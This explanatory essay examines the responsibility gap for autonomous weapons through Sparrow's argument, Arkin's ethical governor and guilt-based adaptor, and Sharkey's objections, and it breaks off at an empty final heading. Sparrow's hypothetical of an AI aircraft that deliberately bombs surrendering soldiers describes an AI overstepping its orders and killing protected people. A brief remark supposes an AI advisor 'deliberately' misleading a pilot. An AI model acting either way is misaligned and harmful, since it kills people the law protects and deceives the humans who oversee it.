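# The accountability gap in autonomous weapons: Sparrow's responsibility argument and Arkin's ethical governor

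## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and Sparrow's 2007 argument

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued since the 2000s about who is accountable for what such a weapon does. In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that nobody could fairly be blamed if one of these machines committed a war crime, and that it would therefore be wrong for armies to use them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that robots with the right software might come to obey the law of war better than soldiers do. The two positions partly address different questions. The debate covers whether anyone is morally responsible for the machine's killings, whether a court or some other body can hold anyone legally accountable for them, and the empirical question of whether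 machines would kill fewer civilians than people do.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

Governments have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, 2026), but the working definitions are similar. The Pentagon's depends on the human operator's role, not on how sophisticated the machine is. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts that discusses lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva, provisionally describes a weapon that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of its targets beforehand. On definitions like these, some autonomous weapons are already in service. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (International Committee of the Red Cross, 2018) includes among them the automatic defences that shoot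 down missiles and shells heading for a ship or a building, and some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target.

Roboticists call a weapon "autonomous" when it does its job without further human input. Even a landmine has a crude autonomy in this sense, since whoever laid it does not decide who sets it off. Philosophers use the word for something more demanding. On Sparrow's account, an agent is autonomous when its actions originate in it and reflect its own ends, and a fully autonomous agent has in some sense chosen those ends by reasoning from its own past experience. A ship's anti-missile gun is autonomous only in the roboticist's sense. The difference matters because only the philosopher's kind of autonomy brings responsibility with it. When an act is really an agent's own and stems from its own ends, other people are, on the whole, not responsible for it,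 but nobody thinks the gun relieves people of responsibility in this way.

### The rules of war and the kinds of responsibility

International humanitarian law, also called the law of war, governs conduct in armed conflict. Its moral counterpart is *jus in bello*, the rules on how armies may fight, as distinct from whether they may start a war. Both include a rule of distinction, which allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians, and a rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive for the military advantage expected. Proportionality can make an attack unlawful even when the target is a military objective, such as an ammunition depot beside a full hospital. The law also protects soldiers who are *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, wounds or capture. States in the GGE on LAWS provisionally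 agreed that the law imposes its obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, not on machines.

Responsibility can be causal, moral or legal. Causal responsibility means only bringing something about, as a storm does when it sinks a ferry and people die. Moral responsibility requires someone who can properly be blamed or praised, and whom it makes sense to ask for reasons. Legal responsibility means that a body of rules makes a person or an institution answer for the harm, for example through prison or payment. These kinds of responsibility do not always coincide. A company may owe compensation for a defect that nobody there could have spotted, and a person may do something vile that no statute forbids. With weapons, causal responsibility is often the easiest kind to establish. The ICRC observes that one may be able to explain why certain combatants died (they matched the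 target description in the software) and still have no justification for attacking them in those circumstances.

Philosophers use the term *responsibility gap* for cases where a machine causes harm and nobody can fairly be held morally responsible. An *accountability gap* is a violation for which the law cannot hold any person or body accountable, though either gap could exist without the other.

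### Matthias and the learning machine

The phrase "responsibility gap" comes from Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004), an article much more about elevators, robot pets and cancer diagnosis than about weapons. Matthias starts from the idea that responsibility requires control. People are responsible for an outcome only if they know the relevant facts and can freely choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, this condition makes it fairly clear who is responsible. The operating manual specifies what the machine will do, and so passes control from the manufacturer to the operator. For example, you are responsible if you burn down your house while using a candle properly, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

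This arrangement fails for machines that learn. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that records how hard each stretch of terrain was to cross and uses those records to steer. The rover drives into a hole, though the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on data it gathered after landing. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse, because the system learns by trial and error while already in use, so its designers cannot remove the errors beforehand. Matthias argues that nobody has enough control over such machines to be justly held responsible for what they do.

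Matthias did not think society could give such machines up, so he concluded that morality and law would have to adapt. That seems bearable when the loss is a rover, and he notes that societies already spread the cost of faultless accidents through taxes and insurance. Sparrow, who does not cite Matthias, considered autonomous weapons, for which spreading the cost looks far from adequate, and concluded that it would be unethical to use them.

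### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines an aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly shown that they want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error or confusion in the orders. The system knew the situation and the likely consequences, and it had reasons for the attack. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it meant to frighten onlooking troops or avenge robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human who did this would immediately face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should be charged when the system does it.

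Set out as premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Fighting a war justly requires that someone can rightly answer, morally and legally, for the deaths in it. A means of fighting whose nature typically rules this out is wrong to use.
2. For killings that an autonomous weapon itself decides on, the candidates are the programmer, the commanding officer and the machine.
3. The programmer, unless negligent, cannot fairly answer for them.
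4. The officer cannot fairly answer for them either, once the machine is really choosing its own targets.
5. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can punish it.
6. So nobody can rightly answer for them, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow's argument depends heavily on its opening premise, for which he gives three grounds. The first is respect. If no one takes responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and we owe their grieving relatives an account of who was responsible and why. Second, he thinks *jus in bello* cannot apply without an identifiable agent, since a rule such as distinction presupposes someone whose conduct it governs. The third ground is deterrence. If nobody can identify the culprits, nobody can prosecute them, and wars will get worse.

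These grounds differ in strength and support slightly different requirements. Respect might be satisfied if someone stepped forward and accepted responsibility, and Champagne and Tonkens (2013) built a reply on this possibility in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*. The strength of the deterrence ground depends on the facts. Losing the threat of prosecution would matter less if machines committed far fewer crimes than soldiers, so Arkin's claim would be relevant here. The point about an identifiable agent is harder to refute, but it seems to require only that somebody decides to use the weapon, and somebody always does. Sparrow thinks that anti-personnel mines and weapons of mass destruction already violate his condition, because their users don't decide which particular people die. Yet he concedes in a note that people readily blame the user of a weapon of mass destruction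 for every death, since the user could foresee the deaths and there is no other plausible culprit.

Sparrow accepts that negligent programmers are to blame when an autonomous weapon attacks the wrong targets, but he argues that careful ones have two excuses. They may have warned the buyers that the system sometimes makes this mistake, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes over the responsibility. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

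The comparison is generous to programmers, because parents do not write their children's goals or build them to an army's specification. Sparrow also weakens the comparison in one of his own notes, where he allows that the machine's "reasons" might just be a calculation over factors that somebody programmed in, such as preserving friendly forces or attacking enemy morale, which an observer then describes as reasons. If a team gave the machine a goal of demoralising the enemy and assigned too little weight to surrender, the bombing would look like a foreseeable result of their work, and they would look negligent.

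**The commanding officer.** Sparrow reports that the armed forces prefer to hold the officer who orders the weapon's use responsible, as with long-range artillery. Shells sometimes land off target, but the officer accepts that risk in giving the order to fire and so is responsible for any deaths, intended or not. Sparrow grants that the analogy may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy amounts only to some unpredictability, but he thinks autonomy has to be more than that. Otherwise, the more autonomous a weapon became, the less anyone could trust it to hit the right target, whereas people want smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable. He thinks autonomous weapons are different because they choose their own targets, and their orders influence what they do without determining it. An officer who sends one out therefore risks punishment for decisions he or she did not control.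 Sparrow admits that the sense in which the machine "could" do otherwise remains "somewhat mysterious".

This is the weakest step in the argument. Officers do not control the decisions of human soldiers either, but no one concludes that they bear no responsibility for what their soldiers do. A soldier can also answer for the crime, while a machine cannot, but this difference shows only that the officer should not carry all of the blame. Sparrow partly concedes the point in another note, where he says it is an oversimplification to claim that an agent's autonomy prevents others from being responsible, since they may have assisted the agent or set up the circumstances. The opening premise requires someone who can rightly answer for the deaths, and a person who is only partly responsible might meet that requirement.

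For Sparrow, to hold someone morally responsible is to treat them as a fit object of punishment or reward. He imagines docking a robot's wages, restraining it, shocking its damage sensors or destroying it, but argues that none of this would be punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that moved us morally. A mechanical fault, such as friction in its gears, would not be enough. We would have to be capable of sympathy for the robot and, if it turned out to be innocent, feel that we had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Sparrow believes that no machine will ever meet this standard, though he does not try to prove it. He adds that a robot that did meet it would be a moral person, so its destruction would matter as a soldier's death does, and there would be no point in sending robots to war.

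Courts punish companies, which feel nothing, and this seems to contradict Sparrow's claim that only something that can suffer can be punished. Champagne and Tonkens reply on Sparrow's behalf that a fine works because it hurts the people who make up the company, whereas a robot has no such people to hurt.

The argument seems to require a machine that is autonomous enough to excuse the officer but not autonomous enough to be blamed itself. Sparrow uses child soldiers to show that this middle ground exists. Children make real decisions, so the adults who order them into action do not control them. But the children do not grasp the full moral dimensions of what they do, so they are not fit objects of punishment either. The problem has little to do with unreliability, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. Sparrow expects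 robots to become autonomous enough to enter this middle ground and to stay there for the foreseeable future.

Sparrow's comparison of autonomous weapons to child soldiers is a good one, but it also weakens his claim that no one is responsible for what the weapons do. When a child soldier kills civilians, it is natural to blame the adult who armed the child, and to blame that adult more because the killer was a child. It is wrong to give a gun to someone who cannot answer for using it. If robots are like child soldiers, deploying them may well be wrong, but someone is responsible for it.

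Sparrow ends with a dilemma. It is unfair to the victims if nobody answers for the killings, but if armies insist that the officer does, the officer may unfairly take the whole blame for something beyond his or her control. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that nobody can be held responsible, since it allows that the officer can be, though unfairly. One can reasonably ask how unfair that is to someone who knew before giving the order that he or she would be held responsible.

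### How far the argument reaches

Sparrow limits his conclusion in several ways. It does not cover the weapons that existed when he wrote, including cruise missiles, which he treats like other long-range weapons that may go awry. It also does not cover accidents, because every war produces some deaths for which no one is justly to blame. A weapon violates the condition only if it typically leaves no one to hold responsible. In the short to medium term, the problem does not arise if a human operator approves each use of lethal force. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a project that Sparrow describes as building a "robot army", assured him by email in 2002 that an operator would approve each use.

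Sparrow expected armies to stop requiring human approval before robots fire. The military reasons for having robots are also reasons for letting them decide when to fire. Combat is getting faster, especially in the air, and may leave too little time for a human to decide. An enemy can also jam or attack the radio link to the operator. Once one country fields weapons that don't need the link, others have a powerful incentive to follow.

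Events so far only partly support this. Activists say drones that can strike independently have been used in some instances in conflict zones, but they have not been widely deployed, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The diplomacy tends to support Sparrow. In their 2025 draft, states in the GGE on LAWS asked for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", with limits on the target types, duration, area and number of autonomous engagements. Limiting the number of autonomous engagements presupposes that some will take place without a person approving each one.

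Sparrow thinks that a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. He describes research on a cockpit display in which an AI interprets the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons, each marked as probable friend or foe. The pilot who fires relies on the AI's judgement, which raises the question of whether the pilot is to blame if that judgement is wrong. The ICRC similarly worries that over-reliance on an algorithm's output would make the human decision that follows less meaningful. Still, pilots have always relied on instruments, and a faulty altimeter creates no responsibility gap. Sparrow's problem returns in full only if the AI's advice counts as a decision of its own, and he does raise the possibility that it might be "'deliberately' misleading".

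The remaining case is a weapon that is merely unpredictable, such as a drone whose image recogniser occasionally mistakes a tractor for a tank. Sparrow says early on that the unpredictability of learning machines is "in itself enough to raise difficult ethical questions", but when he discusses artillery he allows that an officer may remain responsible for a weapon that is only unpredictable. The artillery passage must be his considered view, because his case for excusing the officer depends on autonomy being something more than unpredictability. But "choosing its own targets" can mean two things. The drone chooses targets in the roboticist's sense, as would LOCAAS, a US Air Force munition that Sparrow lists among the weapons of his day, designed to search 33 square miles for targets and pick its own warhead setting. Only choice in the philosopher's sense might excuse the officer, and nobody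 has shown that the drone is capable of it. Champagne and Tonkens therefore take the argument to cover a very restricted range of robots, those that set their own ends, rather than just finding means to ends that people give them, and yet cannot suffer. None of the remote or semi-autonomous military robots that existed when they wrote fell within that range.

Matthias's argument is wider, since his gap requires only a loss of control, and it has some merit. A gunner picks the target and knows roughly how far shells stray, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon, as the ICRC stresses, picks a target description, an area and a period of time without knowing which vehicle the weapon will attack, or when. If the weapon also keeps learning after its tests, the test results are no longer a guide to how it will behave. The artillery comparison then no longer holds, for reasons unrelated to free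 will.

The officer is still to blame for launching a weapon whose errors nobody can estimate, because the officer controls that decision and it is reckless. States in the GGE on LAWS provisionally agreed that using an autonomous weapon is prohibited if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law of war requires. If good tests have instead measured the drone's error rate and found it low, and the officer keeps to the test conditions, then the dead tractor driver is in much the same position as the victim of a stray shell, and Sparrow holds the officer responsible for stray shells.

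## Arkin's case for ethical robots and how the governor works, 2007 to 2013

Arkin compared robots with human soldiers, and the choice of comparison partly determines whether a drone's error rate counts as low. With funding from the US Army Research Office, his laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology designed the *ethical governor*, a software component that checks each lethal action a robot proposes against coded rules and blocks those that fail. He published the design in 2007, followed in 2009 by prototypes and a book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*.

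### The hypothesis

Arkin put his claim most boldly in a 2008 newspaper interview, which the book's publisher quotes: "intelligent robots can behave more ethically in the battlefield than humans currently can". He was more careful in his papers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he wrote that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical, only more ethical than soldiers. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he described the goal as obeying the law of war better than people do, without performing the mission any worse. He thought this attainable, "but not soon and not easily", and mainly in narrow situations where a robot would not need a person's full moral faculties. He had in mind wars between states, with robots working alongside soldiers, rather than the counterinsurgency campaigns of the time.

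Arkin gives six reasons for optimism. A robot need not protect itself, so when it is unsure of a target it can hold its fire and risk destruction, while a frightened soldier might shoot first. It may eventually have better sensors than human eyes, such as radar that penetrates walls. Its designers can leave out the anger and fear that push soldiers towards crimes. It need not suffer from "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new facts into a story they already believe, which may have contributed to the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from many sources faster than a person can. Finally, a robot could watch the soldiers in its squad and report their violations, and its presence alone might restrain them.

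Several of these reasons support taking soldiers off the battlefield but not out of the decision. A remote drone pilot is also out of danger and can use whatever sensors the drone carries, and a robot can report war crimes without being armed. Arkin can reply that remote control has not solved the problem, and he cites press reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. The reasons that favour autonomy itself are speed and freedom from human emotion and bias, but a machine without emotions can still misinterpret what its sensors detect.

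People may also want a robot to do more than behave better than a soldier. Arkin (2009) reported in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* that 66% of participants in his laboratory's online opinion survey wanted higher ethical standards for robots than for soldiers. More than half found it unacceptable for an autonomous robot to take a human life. The typical participant was a young Western man with a positive attitude to robots, so fear of technology is unlikely to explain these answers.

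### The survey of troops in Iraq

Arkin's main evidence about soldiers comes from the fourth survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team. The team questioned 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq between August and October 2006 and asked about ethics for the first time, according to an Army release (Harben 2007, *Mental Health Advisory Team IV Findings Released*). It mailed the forms to bases, where the units' own mental health staff administered them (Cooper, Newton and Yarvis, *Provision of Mental Health Services in Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07*). Officials chose the units that had seen the most combat (Jelinek 2007, *Stress linked to battlefield misconduct*), so the results describe troops under severe strain, not the whole force.

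About 10% of the troops surveyed said they had mistreated non-combatants. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. According to Arkin's list, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not say they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat people as those with low levels, which supports his point about emotion.

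Sources differ on some of the figures. Arkin's list implies that 55% of soldiers would report such a killing or injury, while *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives 44% for the same survey. Either figure is low enough to support his argument.

A larger difficulty is that the survey did not measure how often soldiers unlawfully kill civilians, which is the rate a robot would have to beat. "Mistreating" meant stealing from non-combatants, damaging their property without need, or hitting or kicking them, as Wood (2007) explained in *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. The governor controls the release of weapons, so it would prevent none of these things. The survey does show that many soldiers in heavy combat have alarming attitudes. The Army's acting surgeon general argued that the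 troops had not acted on these thoughts, but that is hard to reconcile with the 10% who admitted mistreating people. Arkin also cites a study of Vietnam veterans that does cover killing, but it counts men who saw atrocities together with those who committed or abetted murder, so it gives no separate rate for the killers.

Short training may also improve soldiers' conduct and so raise the standard that robots have to beat. Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the law of war amid the horror of battle, even when trained. Warner and colleagues tested training of 60 to 90 minutes, in which officers in Iraq discussed film clips with their own troops. They surveyed 397 soldiers of one brigade beforehand and 421 about three months afterwards. The share who reported damaging property unnecessarily fell from 13.6% to 5.0%, and the share willing to report a comrade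 for mistreating a non-combatant rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. However, the study had no untrained control group, and soldiers may have learned which answers their officers wanted.

The evidence also fits Arkin's case poorly because it comes from Iraq in 2006. That war was a counterinsurgency, and Arkin himself thinks robots will not be ready for that kind of fighting in the short term.

### How the governor decides

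The governor sits between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries out its commands. Arkin named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines running within safe limits. When the controller generates a lethal response, the governor either lets it through or replaces it, normally with a "null response", which means the robot does not fire.

The program runs only while three conditions hold: someone has authorised lethal force, military necessity exists, and someone has assumed responsibility. It then goes through these steps:

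1. **Evidence.** The robot's perception system labels a possible target, for example as a combatant, and attaches a degree of certainty to the label. If this falls below a threshold set before the mission, the robot may not fire, though it can manoeuvre for a better look. The governor combines the label with maps and mission data to produce logical assertions, such as "the target is within the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
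2. **Prohibitions.** The governor retrieves the prohibitions that come from the law of war and from the rules of engagement, a force's own orders on when and how its members may use force. Each is a logical formula. The one that protects cultural property is true if the robot has identified a target and the target is close to a cultural landmark. If even one prohibition is true, the robot holds its fire.
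3. **Obligations.** At least one obligation from the rules of engagement must also be true, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged". If none is, the robot may not fire, even at a lawful target.
4. **Proportionality.** The governor looks for a weapon and a release position that would destroy the target with an acceptable amount of collateral damage. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.

When the governor blocks an attack, it reports the rule involved to the operator and the robot's planning software. If the target has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies the target as a non-combatant and sends friendly forces a request to take the person prisoner.

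In Sparrow's example, an aircraft bombs surrendering soldiers. The governor would stop that attack, whatever led the controller to select it, provided the perception system recognised the surrender. In 2013 Arkin still listed recognising people who are *hors de combat* among the "profound technological challenges".

The robot is cautious because it holds fire unless an obligation requires it to shoot and no prohibition forbids it. But a soldier can sometimes show mercy by choosing not to kill an enemy he may lawfully kill, whereas the robot will fire if an obligation applies, no prohibition does, and the expected damage is acceptable, unless an operator intervenes.

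For the proportionality step, the programmers used a table with five levels of military necessity. At level 1 the robot may cause no collateral damage, at level 2 a low amount, and at levels 3 and 4 up to a medium amount. At level 5 even high collateral damage is permissible, so the table never blocks an attack on a target of the highest importance. Other prohibitions, such as the one protecting hospitals, still apply. The programmers described the table's values as hypothetical, but any such table would contain the hardest moral judgement in the system, which is how many civilian deaths a target is worth. A person has to make that judgement in advance, and the robot then looks it up in the table.

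They also invented figures for the weapons. These are the ones for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Effectiveness | Combatant damage radius | Non-combatant damage radius | Structural damage radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

*Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, describes a search over weapons, targeting patterns and release positions for the combination that makes success most likely while minimising collateral damage. The prototype's pseudocode is narrower. It starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release position that would destroy the target. It discards positions that violate a prohibition and keeps the one with the least "carnage", an estimate based on casualties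 and structural damage. If that amount is unacceptable for the target's level of necessity, the program tries a less effective weapon. If it is acceptable, the search ends without checking whether a less effective weapon would kill fewer civilians.

### The cemetery and the convoy

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone in MissionLab, their laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. They set the controller to attack every enemy it identified so that the governor would have attacks to evaluate.

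In one case the drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, inside a kill zone where it has permission to fire. The governor records that the target is identified, in the kill zone and near a cultural landmark. This triggers the prohibition on attacking cultural property, so the governor suppresses the attack and reports why. The case is loosely modelled on a 2006 event in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, so the governor matched a decision that people had already made correctly.

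In the other, harder case, the drone is armed with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. It finds an enemy convoy with a hospital to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out the attack as a whole, and the obligation to engage convoys applies. The necessity level is 2, so only low collateral damage is acceptable. The governor rejects release positions from which a GBU-12 would damage the hospital or the apartment building. It finds a position that spares both and releases the bomb, although the people in the taxi may die.

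On the invented figures, a Hellfire endangers non-combatants only within 20 feet, so missiles would probably have spared the taxi unless it was almost beside the convoy. Each missile has a 20% chance of success, so four would have about a 59% chance if the shots are independent, compared with 90% for one bomb. A commander might reasonably prefer the bomb, but the program never compares the two options. It therefore falls short of the principle Arkin wanted it to follow, the philosopher Michael Walzer's "double intention", which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths as far as possible and not merely tolerate them as a side effect. A programmer could fix this by making the program compare the weapons before choosing one, so the flaw is in the prototype rather than in the idea of a governor.

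The simulations show that the program can apply its rules when its description of the situation is correct. They provide little evidence about the hypothesis, because nobody compared the governor's decisions with soldiers' decisions in the same scenes. Arkin and colleagues also assumed accurate target recognition, which they acknowledged was beyond the state of the art in most situations. They expected better sensors and more data to solve this eventually.

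### A variable called guilt

Because the governor's estimates may be wrong, the team added an *ethical adaptor*, which restricts the robot's weapons after attacks that go badly. It keeps a running score called "guilt", which rises when people criticise the robot's conduct or when the damage after an attack exceeds the governor's estimate by more than a set margin. The score cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides it. The adaptor disables each class of weapon once the score passes that class's threshold, which is lower for more destructive weapons. At the maximum score, it disables all weapons until people have reviewed the mission, though the robot can still do reconnaissance.

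In the worked example, a robotic helicopter bombs a target and expects to harm no civilians, but two non-combatants die and a nearby building is badly damaged. The adaptor multiplies each kind of harm by a weight and scales the total by the importance of the mission, here 0.75:

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

The 2 represents two deaths, each with a weight of 1. The 50 and the 25 are penalties for exceeding the permitted casualties and structural damage. The score is now high enough to disable the bombs, so the helicopter uses Hellfire missiles against its next target. More unexpected deaths follow, the score reaches its maximum of 100, and the adaptor disables all the helicopter's weapons.

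The two deaths add only 1.5 points. Nearly all the "guilt" comes from the robot's underestimate of the damage. This makes sense as a safeguard against a faulty damage estimator, but it is a strange model of guilt. The adaptor's self-assessment adds guilt only when the damage exceeds the governor's estimate, so it would add nothing if the taxi's occupants died as predicted. A single friendly casualty, by contrast, has infinite weight and disables every weapon at once. The team chose the weights arbitrarily and did not recommend them for real missions, but different weights would not make the self-assessment count foreseen deaths.

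The researchers say that the robot does not feel guilt the way a person might. The adaptor therefore does not make the robot something that can be punished in Sparrow's sense, and the researchers looked for responsibility among people instead.

### The responsibility advisor and the reply to Sparrow

Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, respond to Sparrow directly. They agree that someone must clearly be responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, but argue that this is feasible. They propose a *responsibility advisor*, a program the operator must complete before a mission. The operator logs in with a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and chooses a mission that a superior has already approved. The program then presents the obligations to use lethal force one at a time, with related cases from the news, and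 the operator must accept each obligation. It does the same for any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

The advisor also manages overrides. One operator can immediately stop the robot from firing. Overriding the governor to make the robot fire would take two people, ideally the operator and a superior, who would first see the rules they were about to break. The system would report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues generally advise against this second override and suggest that it might be better to leave it out of the design, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing". They regard a robot made to fire this way as an extension of the soldier, and the people who gave the order as fully responsible.

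To test the advisor, an experimenter played a naive user and checked whether it displayed the right rules. It did so for the cemetery scenario and for a mission based on footage in which an American helicopter crew was instructed to kill a wounded man. The researchers tested only whether the software worked, and left it to further experiments to find out whether people who use it obey the law more often.

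Their stronger answer to Sparrow is the robot's design. Arkin uses "autonomy" only in the roboticist's sense and says that his machines have no moral agency, so the officer cannot claim, as Sparrow allows, that the machine really chose for itself. Nor can the programmers say that the machine learned its own rules, because the team kept opaque machine learning out of the governor and the other ethical components. The adaptor was meant to be able to propose new prohibitions after a mission, but the rules could not change during a mission, and the operator would see any changes before the next one. Matthias himself granted that people can check and correct a machine whose rules are explicit. If the rules are wrong, responsibility falls on those who wrote them, translated them into code or approved their use.

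This works for the rules but not for the perception system that supplies their inputs. If a learning system labels a farmer as a combatant, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still let the robot kill him. The operator accepted an obligation to attack combatants without knowing that the system would count this man as one. The operator's typed name does show that they knowingly accepted the risk, much as Champagne and Tonkens propose, but whether that makes it fair to blame them is disputed.

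Arkin nevertheless held in 2013 that a human must always bear ultimate responsibility for using these weapons, as with other weapons. He said the law should hold scientists, industrialists, policymakers, commanders and soldiers to account for violations. His list makes it less likely that nobody is responsible, but it does not settle how to divide the blame among them.

### A moratorium rather than a ban

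Arkin's humanitarian argument depends on robots eventually proving better than soldiers. If they do, he thinks there may be a moral duty to use them. He accuses Human Rights Watch of inconsistency because it had urged armies to use precision-guided munitions in cities, yet seeks to ban these robots before research has settled the matter. He also doubts that anyone could enforce a ban, citing a pope's ban on the crossbow in 1139.

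Yet Arkin was open to restrictions on autonomous weapons. He supported the call by Christof Heyns, a United Nations expert on unlawful killings, for a moratorium until the technology met international standards. He wrote that he was "not averse" to a ban if international society wanted one. He also wrote that existing law already forbids the use of these weapons until they can adequately distinguish civilians from combatants and judge proportionality. However, he doubted that states would agree even to a moratorium unless someone showed that the weapons clearly violated the law of war.

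## Sharkey's objections to the governor and the evidence since, 2008 to 2026

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, wanted more than a moratorium. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he called on states to ban or severely restrict autonomous weapons until they had discussed how the machines might pass an "innocents discrimination test". By 2012 he wanted a total ban on developing them and had come to see Arkin's work as an obstacle, because it encouraged people to believe software would solve the problem.

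### Telling civilians from combatants

Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, argues that robots lack three things they would need to obey the rule of distinction, one of which is adequate sensing. Cameras, lasers and infrared sensors may show that something is a human being, but little more. The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, dives at any radar that its database does not list as friendly, and it cannot detect whether the radar is on an anti-aircraft station or the roof of a school. Sharkey thought robots might acquire limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years.

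Sharkey also objects that robots lack a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and a 1977 protocol defines a civilian only as someone who is not a combatant. This objection is weaker now because image recognition systems learn categories from labelled examples, so nobody has to write a definition. The protocol also requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, and Arkin's certainty threshold is a crude version of that rule. But somebody still has to label the examples, and a picture of a man with a rifle often doesn't show whether he is a fighter. Sparrow (2016) points out in *Robots and respect* that men in many war zones carry weapons as a matter of honour. The threshold also protects civilians only if the system's certainty is low when it should be.

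The third thing is common sense about how people behave. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. Arkin's governor did hold its fire at a funeral in simulation, but only because its data marked the cemetery as a cultural landmark. If the men had been digging a grave in an unmarked field, the rule that stopped the attack would not have applied. Sharkey suspected that human-level discrimination might be computationally intractable, though he acknowledged in a note that an unforeseen breakthrough could prove him wrong.

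### Easy and hard proportionality

Sharkey divides proportionality into two problems. The easy one is choosing and aiming a munition to minimize collateral damage, and the US military already had software for this, called "bugsplat". The hard one is deciding whether to attack at all. He imagines a strike near a school with 200 children in it. Good software might pick a bomb that kills 50 of them instead of all 200, but it would not determine whether the target justified killing 50 children.

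The governor addresses the easy problem by searching through weapons and release positions. Its table of necessity levels partly addresses the hard problem, since it can rule out every available attack, but the table only records a judgement that a person made earlier. Sharkey is therefore right that the machine does not do the weighing, although he is wrong to say that Arkin was not doing research on proportionality.

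Arkin's defenders can reply that a commander who sets the limit before the mission is doing what Sharkey asked for, since he insists that accountable human commanders should make these decisions. Sharkey also admits that commanders judge subjectively, with no objective metric, but other people can at least inspect a written limit before anyone dies.

The limit goes out of date as circumstances change. Sparrow notes that the number of civilian deaths an attack could justify depends on what will happen if the army does not attack now and whether it is likely to get another chance. Suppose the convoy in Arkin's simulation was heading for a bridge that collapsed an hour ago. Destroying the convoy is now less useful, but the necessity level stays the same until somebody changes it. Keeping the robot in radio contact would help, but it would remove one of the main military reasons for making the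 robot autonomous.

### What the governor leaves to others

Sharkey calls the governor a "back-end system", meaning that it works only on information from perception systems that other people have yet to build. By itself it cannot tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Sharkey is right, and Arkin's team had openly assumed accurate target recognition. The objection matters for Arkin's hypothesis, which is about how the whole robot will behave and so depends on someone building a perception system that works. It does not count against the governor as a component, just as relying on somebody else's speedometer does not count against a speed limiter.

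Sharkey adds that the governor "has no inference engine". Taken literally, this is wrong about the prototype, which tested logical formulas against its data. His wider complaint is that the system has no method for working out how the law applies in a particular context, or for resolving conflicts between laws in novel situations. The prototype resolved conflicts bluntly, by letting any prohibition outweigh every obligation. It had no method for interpreting the law, and its programmers had done that beforehand.

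### Wishful mnemonics

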